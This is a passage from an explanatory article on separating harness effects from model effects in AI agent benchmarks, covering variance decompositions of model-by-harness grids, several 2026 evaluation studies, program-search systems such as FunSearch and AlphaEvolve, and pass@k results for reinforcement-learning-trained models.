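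The line is harder to draw if the tools persist. *Continual Harness* (Karten) presents a system in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon games, the system started without any stored memory or hand-made tools. After a few hundred games, such a system would have a library of skills as specialised as anything an engineer might supply, and a second system that received a copy would begin with the same advantage. Evaluators measuring how well a system handles unfamiliar games therefore have to report whether it started the test with any stored notes or tools.

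## Experiments that cross several models with several harnesses

ARC Prize published adapter scores only for GPT-6 Astra, so its results can't show whether a rival would have gained as much. A *factorial* experiment supplies the missing scores by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026, and their conclusions differ sharply. The harness accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the variation in scores in one study and 1.5 per cent in another. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose.

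### Splitting the variance of a grid

The usual analysis divides the variation in scores among the models, the harnesses, their interaction and the noise between repeated runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's own average lies above or below $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is whatever remains of the pair's average after adding those terms, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between one run and the pair's average. If every pair has the same number of runs, squaring each term and summing over all the runs gives four quantities that add up exactly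 to the total variation:

$$SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_{MH} + SS_E$$

Dividing each sum of squares by the total, $SS_T$, turns it into a share. Every cell of the grid has both a model and a harness, so interaction here is a departure from the grid's averages rather than from a baseline, as it was under the credit rules.

Suppose two models each run once in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
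|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Average | 45 | 56 | 50.5 |

The model averages lie 0.5 from the grand average, the harness averages lie 5.5 from it, and the interaction in each cell is plus or minus 4.5. Squaring these and multiplying by the number of cells, four, gives 1, 121 and 81, which total 203. The models account for 0.5 per cent of the variance, the harnesses for 60 per cent and the interaction for 40 per cent. With a single run per cell, any noise cannot be separated from the interaction. The ranking also reverses, with B leading by 10 points in the first harness and A by 8 in the second.

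In a two-by-two grid, the ranking of the two models reverses between harnesses exactly when the interaction share is larger than the model share. The harness share does not matter, because the harness effect raises or lowers both models' scores by the same amount.

Suppose the comparison also includes a weak model C, which scores 10 and 15. A and B keep the same scores and still swap ranks between the two harnesses, but the model share rises from 0.5 to 90 per cent, while the harness share falls to 6 per cent and the interaction share to 4 per cent. The shares depend on which models and harnesses are sampled, and a different sample can produce very different shares. They also don't show how large the differences in score are, since scores that range from 50 to 52 can have the same shares as scores that range from 10 to 90.

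### The claim that harnesses matter more than models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for the harness in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. In their "Binding Constraint Thesis", they argue that when models of comparable ability perform tasks with many steps, scores often vary as much with the harness as with the model, or more. They explain this by treating the harness as the controller in a feedback loop. The model receives only the context that the harness builds. It can use information from earlier steps only if the harness passes it back, and can correct a mistake only if the harness reports it. They exclude short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the others.

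Some public evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. In a standard harness called SEAL, six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the six, and it reached 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. That gain of 9.5 points is about twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores in SEAL. The figures come from a leaderboard run by the company Morph and include no other model's score in Claude Code, so it is unclear whether Claude Code is a better harness in general or one that suits Claude.

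Zhang and colleagues also cite a search tool that added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They treat this as visible interaction between model and harness, but such uniform gains show almost no interaction. If both models gained 2.1 to 2.2 points, they could swap ranks only if they started within 0.1 points of each other. Otherwise, the reversal must come from giving the tool to only one of them.

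Harness effects can be enormous without changing a ranking. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, tests agents on nine benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues quote its results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, for SWE-Agent, a harness built for editing code, and for HAL's general-purpose harness:

| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist |
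|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% |

Both models lose 34 points in the general harness, and Sonnet leads by 22 points in each harness. The harness accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in these four scores, the model for 30 per cent and the interaction between them for none. A third model, o4-mini, changed by nearly 48 points, so the effect varied across HAL's models. The 34-point difference is also specific to these two harnesses. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared specialised harnesses with HAL's, caution that many of their results are relative to a HAL baseline.

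### Three coding models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues then ran a controlled grid on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each pair and a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal harness keeps the entire history and doesn't retry tools that fail. The improved harness compresses the history, retrieves relevant earlier steps and retries failed tools. The full harness adds checks on the model's work, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The average percentages solved were:

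| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues calculate a "harness variance" of 18.48, which is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, averaged over the models. They also calculate a "model variance" of 2.37, which is the variance of scores within one harness, averaged over the harnesses. Harness variance is therefore 7.8 times model variance.

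Both averages include the interaction. Wang and colleagues proved that in a balanced grid with $N$ runs in total,

$$\overline{HV} = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{N}, \qquad \overline{MV} = \frac{SS_M + SS_{MH}}{N}$$

A model's scores differ between harnesses both because some harnesses are better in general and because some suit that model. In the coding grid, the model accounts for 2.9 per cent of the variance, the harness for 87.6 and the interaction between them for 9.5. The published "model variance" includes the interaction, which makes up about three-quarters of it. The harness effect alone is about 30 times the model effect alone, so the published ratio of 7.8 understates the gap. The harness effect is larger under either calculation, because the published ratio adds the same interaction term to both effects.

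The grid could hardly have produced a large model share, because Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored between 44.6 and 45.4 on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. A grid with three well-made harnesses and one much weaker model might have shown a larger effect from models than from harnesses. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to choose similar models, since their thesis is about such models, and they don't claim that the ratio is universal. They also acknowledge that harnesses affect scores on the leaderboard they used to judge whether the models were comparable. The gain of 8.5 to 13 points from a better harness is more useful to a developer than the ratio, since it doesn't depend on how similar the models were.

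The ranking reversals are less secure. Comparing each pair of models across each pair of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the order reverses in six. Three of the six depend on half-point leads, each equal to one extra success in 200 attempts. There are two such leads, and both were ties in the first of the two runs. In the stronger reversal, GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal harness but trailed it by 2 in the full one. This reversal appeared in both runs, but they used the same 100 tasks, so it might not appear with a different set.

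### Larger grids

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range, with ten models run in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and software tasks. Programs scored the files that each system produced, giving partial credit for completed parts of a task. The scores of nine models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across the harnesses. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

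One model like that can dominate a variance calculation. The published averages give these shares, in per cent:

| Systems included | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models, all seven harnesses | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| Without Qwen | 71 | 11 | 17 |
| Without Qwen or Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 28 | 41 |
| Without Qwen, Gemma or the Nanobot harness | 44 | 5 | 51 |

Dropping Qwen removes most of the interaction. Dropping Gemma as well, which was weak in every harness, cuts the model share by more than half, and then dropping Nanobot, the weakest harness overall, nearly eliminates the harness share. Among the remaining eight models and six harnesses, no harness is much better than the others on average, and about half of the variance comes from particular pairings and noise. All four rows describe the same experiment, so anyone who quotes one row as the importance of the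 harness needs to say which systems it covers.

Each combination of task, model and harness ran only once, so the shares can't show how much of the last column is real. In a better test, Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then checked the choice on other tasks. Compared with using one harness for everything, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction, so any interaction in the average scores is apparently too small or too unstable to exploit. Matching harness to model did raise the share of tasks completed in full, by about 2.5 points. For example, GLM-5.3 averaged 70.3 in OpenCode and 68.6 in Codex, but its share of fully completed tasks was 13.5 points higher in OpenCode.

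Wang and colleagues repeated every run, which lets them separate interaction from noise. They tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each pair, or 8,025 attempts. The shares of variance, in per cent, were:

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Finding facts in long records | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
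| Clinical data work | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Work in a web browser | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The study's "harness share" is the sum of the harness and interaction columns, about a quarter of the total. Adding the interaction to the model column instead would give a "model share" of 69 per cent. Both sums are valid, but harness shares from different studies are comparable only if they include the same components.

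Some of the measured interaction is noise. A pair's average over three runs still differs a little from its true average, and the calculation counts that difference as interaction. With five models, five harnesses and three runs, the interaction share expected from noise alone is about a third of the repeated-run share. That accounts for roughly 6 of the 11.9 points of interaction on average, and nearly 13 of the 14.1 points for clinical data work, where almost every system failed almost every task.

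The medical results also show that the choice of models can change whether model or harness variance is larger. For finding facts in long records, harness variance is 0.64 times model variance with all five models, but 1.45 times with only the three models in the main comparison.

Much of the harness effect came from whether the system submitted an answer at all. On clinical calculation and record searches, the proportion of attempts that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. About one in six answers appeared only in the model's final message, not in the required file. Wang and colleagues accepted these answers, but counting only those in the file would have changed the harness rankings.

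### General-assistant questions and the cost of small samples

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used fewer harnesses and found larger effects. GAIA is a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with up to three attempts at each. The first harness, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, gives those three roles to separate calls of the same model. The third, Planner-then-executor, requires the model to write a complete plan before using any tools.

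On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with Planner-Actor-Rater. That 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts are counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across harnesses on the same questions. A statistical test showed clear evidence of an interaction between model and harness, whether or not Starace included the affected attempts.

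The reported accuracies and gaps imply that the ranking of two developers' models reversed between harnesses. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 76 to 69 per cent with ReAct, but Gemini led by 86 to 82 with planner-then-executor. ReAct also had different tools, including a full web browser in place of a search tool. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore do not separate the effect of the loop's structure from that of the tools. The models ran with reasoning mode off, which may have increased the benefit of an explicit planning step.

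Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's models, results on the easier questions partly supported this, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest, gained the most from the harness. By contrast, across the ten models that Yao and colleagues tested, those with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. A weak model that uses a harness's tools poorly can fail badly, as Qwen did in Goose, while a strong model may have more ability for a good harness to bring out. Both effects are plausible, so it isn't safe to generalise about whether stronger models depend more or less on the harness.

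Small experiments can easily show models changing rank between harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for three models in four harnesses on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score varied by 26.7 points across the harnesses, and its rank relative to the two Claude models changed too. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per harness, once each, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by a single task in three of the four harnesses. The finding that ReAct was the worst harness for all three models is probably more reliable than any of the changes in rank.

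### Experiments that found small harness effects

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 per cent in Goose and 50 per cent in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38, 46 and 46 per cent. Changing the harness changed a model's score by at most 8 percentage points, and with only 50 tasks most of the differences could be noise. Even for the largest gap, the 95 per cent interval ends at exactly zero. The variance formula would attribute a third of the variation in these six scores to the harness, but that share is large only because the total variation is small.

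The harnesses had similar overall pass rates but failed in different ways. With both models, Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. OpenHands solved 69 per cent of the tasks that required writing a program from scratch, against 38 per cent for each of the other two, though each figure covers only 16 attempts. A buyer choosing a harness for one kind of work might therefore have a stronger preference than one comparing only overall pass rates.

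In the study, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but the token counting looks doubtful. With Qwen, Goose's figure comes to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. That per-turn figure is implausibly low because harnesses normally resend the growing conversation to the model on every turn, and Goose's counter may omit the repeated text. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting could contribute to the ratio but consider it robust. In a larger experiment by Yao and colleagues, with other tasks and models, OpenCode averaged 331,000 tokens per task and Goose 249,000, a ratio of only 1.3.

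*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate of the harness's share. It reports over 25,000 runs of three models in two harnesses, across eight scientific fields, in a set of simulated laboratories called Corral. A statistical model of success attributed 41.4 per cent of the explained variance to the language model's reasoning ability, 30.1 per cent to the field and breadth of the task, and 1.5 per cent to the harness. The researchers estimated reasoning ability from separate question-and-answer tests, so the 41.4 per cent isn't directly comparable with the model shares in the other experiments.

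The choice of systems again favours crediting the model over the harness. The three models, GPT-4o from August 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, differ widely in ability. The two harnesses, ReAct and a structured tool-calling loop, are both fairly simple. This is close to adding model C to the small grid while choosing two similar harnesses.

A further experiment better supports crediting the models. Ríos-García and colleagues gave the systems part of a transcript from an earlier successful attempt, which is more help than most harnesses can offer. One or two correct steps improved results in fields where the task was mainly to carry out a known procedure, but only a nearly complete solution helped when the system had to form and test hypotheses. This suggests that hints can't fix some failures, although a harness can also run tests and compare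 candidates, which a transcript can't.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. Critics had suggested that METR underestimated models by not using the developers' harnesses. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples, which is no better than chance. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Quadrupling the token limit for Claude Code barely changed the estimate.

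Opus 4.5 also gained 9.5 points in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro. The results are compatible because that gain was relative to SEAL, on different tasks, and a product harness can be much better than one alternative without being better than another. Both products are also designed for a person who checks in on the work, and in METR's tests GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR has preliminary signs that which of its own two harnesses works better depends on the model, with Opus doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

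Wider surveys of models tend to find that rankings are stable across harnesses. According to Starace, Ndzomga (2026) evaluated 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, and found that changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates separate abilities for models and harnesses from results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Its model estimates correlated at 0.974 with estimates from a single fixed harness. According to the paper, the figure may be so high because the 38 models appeared with an average of only about three harnesses each. The fixed-harness results were also part of the full data, so the two sets of estimates weren't independent.

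Two harnesses can produce similar rankings over a wide range of models but reverse the order of the leaders. In the small grid with model C, scores in the two harnesses correlate at 0.92, yet the top two models change places. That kind of stability is enough for a regulator sorting dozens of models into broad classes, but not for someone choosing between the best two.

Average effects can likewise mislead by hiding large effects in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses about 60,000 results from safety benchmarks and finds that the harness had a negligible effect on average. The interaction between harness and benchmark was about three times as large, but still accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the variance. Yet the harness changed one DeepSeek model's score on a truthfulness test by 47.5 points.

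### What a locked harness settles

Evaluators who want to compare models often run them all in the same harness, so that any effect the harness has equally on every model cancels out. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about running models under the same conditions on agent leaderboards. In HAL's results for Sonnet and GPT-5, either harness would have given the right gap of 22 points, but comparing Sonnet in the general harness with GPT-5 in SWE-Agent would have put GPT-5 ahead by 12.

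Locking the harness doesn't remove its interaction with the model. In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. An evaluator who followed the locking procedure correctly would therefore have reported a different winner depending on which harness they locked. Some of those leads were within the noise. More runs in the locked harness would have made its ranking more precise, but couldn't have shown whether that ranking held in other harnesses.

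A locked harness can also hide real differences between models by making decisions that the models would otherwise make. In the Battleship experiment by Jung and Son, GPT-5-mini won 77.8 per cent of games when it chose every move, while the smaller GPT-5-nano won only 29.6 per cent. If an evaluator ran each model in the harness with belief tracking and planning, which never calls a language model, both would win 74.1 per cent, and the model share would be zero. That result would be accurate for that harness, but it could not be used to compare the models.

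An alternative is to give each model the harness that suits it best. METR's comparison did something like this by using ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. This gives a better estimate of what each model can do, but the evaluator must put similar effort into each one, since trying twenty harnesses for one model and two for another will usually favour the first. The evaluator should also choose the harness on one set of tasks and report scores from another, as Yao and colleagues did. Otherwise, the best of many noisy scores will overstate the model's performance.

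Zhang and colleagues accept either a locked harness or a factorial grid, as long as the evaluator discloses the harness. The smallest grid that can reveal a reversal has two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, computing environment, scoring program and stopping rules held constant. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of reversals alongside the variances, because in a larger grid a large interaction can occur without a reversal and a small one can occur with one.

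A full grid can be inexpensive. Their grid of three models, three harnesses and 1,800 attempts cost $215.79. A grid of that size would be far more expensive on ARC-AGI-3, where a single Astra run cost over $17,000, so evaluators of the longest tasks may have to settle for a locked harness and perhaps one alternative. For them, Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists the tools, memory, retries, limits and checks behind each score. The card would let readers see whether two published scores came from the same harness, though it can't supply results for combinations that weren't tested.

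## Sampling loops, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

A harness can use a verifier to choose among a model's outputs during a task, and training can use the same verifier to decide which outputs the model should learn to produce more often. People tend to credit the first improvement to the harness and the second to the weights, even when both come from the same verifier.

### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

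In 2024, GPT-4o solved 5 per cent of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's benchmark, when evaluators asked it directly for the answers. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a harness in which GPT-4o solved 43 per cent. Each puzzle comes with a few solved examples, typically three, called demonstration pairs. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, and the harness ran them on the demonstration pairs. The model then debugged the most promising failures, and the harness selected programs by how well they reproduced the demonstrations.

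ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the number of programs as 2,048 per puzzle. Accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of programs. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the approach would reach 85 per cent with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. Going from 2,048 to 100 million takes about 15.6 doublings, so their estimate implies a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling.

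Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of small programs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he holds that a prompt fetches one of these programs and applies it, but that the model can't adapt it to anything new. On this view, GPT-4o supplied familiar pieces, and the adapting happened when the harness had it write many programs and tested them. Greenblatt's result is easier to reconcile with Chollet's view because Chollet had suggested in 2019 that deep learning could guide a search over programs. He and his colleagues don't divide the score between the model and the search. They argue that any search scores higher with more computation, so a score should be credited to an approach together with its compute budget.

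An older entry with no language model gives a baseline for GPT-4o's contribution. It won the 2020 competition by brute force, trying combinations of operations on grids. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports these scores:

| System | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's harness with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| Brute-force search from 2020 | 39% | 17% |
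| GPT-4o, asked directly | 9% | 5% |

Greenblatt's system beats brute force by 3 points on the public puzzles and by 26 on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize suspects that the public set is easier and lists overfitting among the possible reasons, so the 26-point gap is probably the better measure of the system's advantage. Even the brute-force baseline includes human knowledge of the puzzles, because people chose the operations that the search could combine.

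Other entrants' systems briefly trained a model on each puzzle's demonstration pairs before it predicted the answer. One with 8 billion parameters scored 47.5 per cent on the semi-private puzzles, while no system that predicted grids directly with fixed weights had scored above 11 per cent. The weights changed during the test, so anyone who credits "the weights" has to say which version they mean. A system called SOAR trains a model on the records of its own searches, so what the harness finds by searching becomes part of the weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that SOAR improved open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52 per cent.

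Search has also become much cheaper since 2024. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a program-search system that reached 77.1 per cent for an estimated $2.56 per puzzle, whereas the earlier estimate for reaching 85 per cent had implied tens of thousands of dollars. The search design had changed and better models had become available, so the saving can't be attributed to either one alone.

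### How FunSearch works

Greenblatt's harness checked programs against known outputs, whereas FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects that nobody has found. This is possible when a candidate is much easier to check than to discover. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three on a line, in a space where each coordinate has three possible values. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only for spaces of up to six dimensions.

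Before the search starts, people write an evaluator that scores a cap set, a trivial starting program, and a skeleton. The skeleton begins with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The loop then repeats these steps:

1. The harness takes two earlier programs from its store, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The model writes the next version.
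2. The evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it fails or breaks the rules, and otherwise records its score.
3. The program joins one of several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, the harness deletes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island.
4. The programs that remain supply the material for later prompts, so one improvement can lead to another.

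FunSearch kept its model, Codey, frozen throughout and took on the order of a million samples to produce its results. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, a researcher would need about 80 runs for a 90 per cent chance of finding it at least once. If each run used about a million samples, FunSearch sampled an average of 35 million programs for each run that found the cap set.

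Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe their model, Codey, makes little use of the problem's context, and they describe it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They chose a fast model over a better one and found that the exact choice mattered little, provided the model had trained on enough code. Under the replacement rule, Codey therefore gets little credit when the substitute is another code model. It would probably get far more if the substitute were traditional genetic programming, which makes random edits using operations that someone has to design for each problem.

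The harness stored what had worked and kept the search from settling too early on one idea. Prompts with two earlier programs gave better results than prompts with one, but adding more helped less and less. The skeleton ruled out some programs, but it also improved the results because the model didn't have to keep rewriting parts that people already knew how to write.

The researchers also contributed during the search. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the next searches to symmetric solutions. Those searches raised the bound to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the total improvement came after people read the code. But they noticed the symmetry only because FunSearch had written a program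 short enough to read.

### AlphaEvolve and its imitators

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents FunSearch's successor, in which several language models directly edit an algorithm's code. The loop is much the same as FunSearch's. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a model mutates the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. In an independent review of both systems, Ernest Davis counts thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, against four for FunSearch. He attributes the wider range to technical extensions of the same basic idea.

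Open-source versions of this loop make it easier to test the parts separately. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results on AlphaEvolve's packing problems with an open model of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3-Coder, and with Google's Gemini 2.5 models:

| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve, Qwen | CodeEvolve, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 |
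| 32 circles in a square | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
| 11 hexagons | Lower | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |
| 12 hexagons | Lower | 3.94191 | 4.01092 | 4.00001 |

With either model, CodeEvolve slightly beats AlphaEvolve on circles in a square. On the other three problems, it does better with Gemini than with Qwen but never beats AlphaEvolve. The benefit of better weights in this harness therefore varies even among problems that look alike.

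*CodeEvolve* also compares the full loop with a naive baseline. For 26 circles, the baseline matched the full loop but needed more than twice as many evaluations. For 32 circles, only the full loop beat AlphaEvolve. An evaluator who tested only the first problem might conclude that the loop just reduces the number of evaluations needed, and miss that it determined whether the system set a record on the second.

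Loops can also bring in knowledge from outside the model. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares evolution with and without a step that searches the research literature:

| Task | Starting score | Without literature | With literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting molecular properties | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Circle packing | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

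The paper says that evolution from the model's own knowledge makes limited progress. That is a fair description of the molecule results, where it produced a quarter of the total gain, but it produced 90 per cent of the gain on circle packing. The remaining gains depended partly on the people who wrote the literature.

*CVEvolve* (2026) suggests that the loop's design can matter a great deal. It compared three loops on one scientific data-processing task and measured their errors on data the searches had not used. The CVEvolve loop, which lets the model inspect the data and decide what to do next, had an error of 0.12. OpenEvolve and ERA, which follow fixed stages, had errors of 0.23 and 0.50, even though both ran until they stopped improving. The comparison covered only one task, apparently with one run of each loop, so the ranking could easily change on another task or in a repeat run. Some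 of CVEvolve's advantage may also be due to the model, since this loop leaves more decisions to it.

### A general model in a narrow system

Codey can write programs for many purposes, but FunSearch with the cap-set evaluator produces only functions that rank points, because the evaluator gives no score to anything else. The combined system can therefore beat every mathematician at one problem. The program it produces is even narrower, although a general model wrote it.

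FunSearch also improved methods for packing items into bins as they arrive. On one set of simulated problems with 100,000 items, a common method used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the program FunSearch found used 0.03 per cent more. FunSearch used the same loop and model as for cap sets, but people had written a new evaluator and skeleton, so the system's ability to handle both problems was partly due to them.

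*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that registers small improvements, and a program skeleton with one part left to fill in. They consider theorem proving outside its scope because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof.

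### Success within k attempts

Researchers who want to compare search at run time with training often use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of passing is $1-(1-p)^k$. To estimate pass@k for one problem from $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, they calculate

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

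which is one minus the chance that $k$ samples drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct answers in 10 samples, pass@1 is 20 per cent and pass@5 is 78 per cent.

A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but stops it from ever trying the approach that works on the second:

| | First problem, per try | Second problem, per try | pass@1 | pass@256 |
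|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in models trained by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this method, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models usually overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

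The effect grew with training. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 821 competition-level problems, using an algorithm called GRPO:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

There are exceptions, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on these problems, and all six did so on an easier benchmark, MATH500. The margins were at most 1.2 points, so the safer reading is that these short training runs hardly changed what the model could solve in 256 attempts.

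Comparing which problems each model solved gives more direct evidence. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model could also solve 19 of them.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six questions they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The same trend appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

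### Whether training only moves search into the weights

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already do the reasoning seen in the trained models, and that training made it easier to find. If so, reinforcement learning does at training time roughly what Greenblatt's harness did at run time. Training also captures only part of what search can find. In the table above, 450 steps of training raised pass@1 by 18 points, while giving the base model 256 attempts would have raised the score by 59 points.

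Those 59 points depend on having a verifier that can recognise the correct answer among 256 attempts. Somebody working on a new problem may not have one, and would then get 10.2 per cent from the base model on a single attempt, compared with 28.3 per cent from the trained model. Moving search into the weights therefore has a practical value that pass@k does not measure, because the verifier is needed during training but not afterwards.

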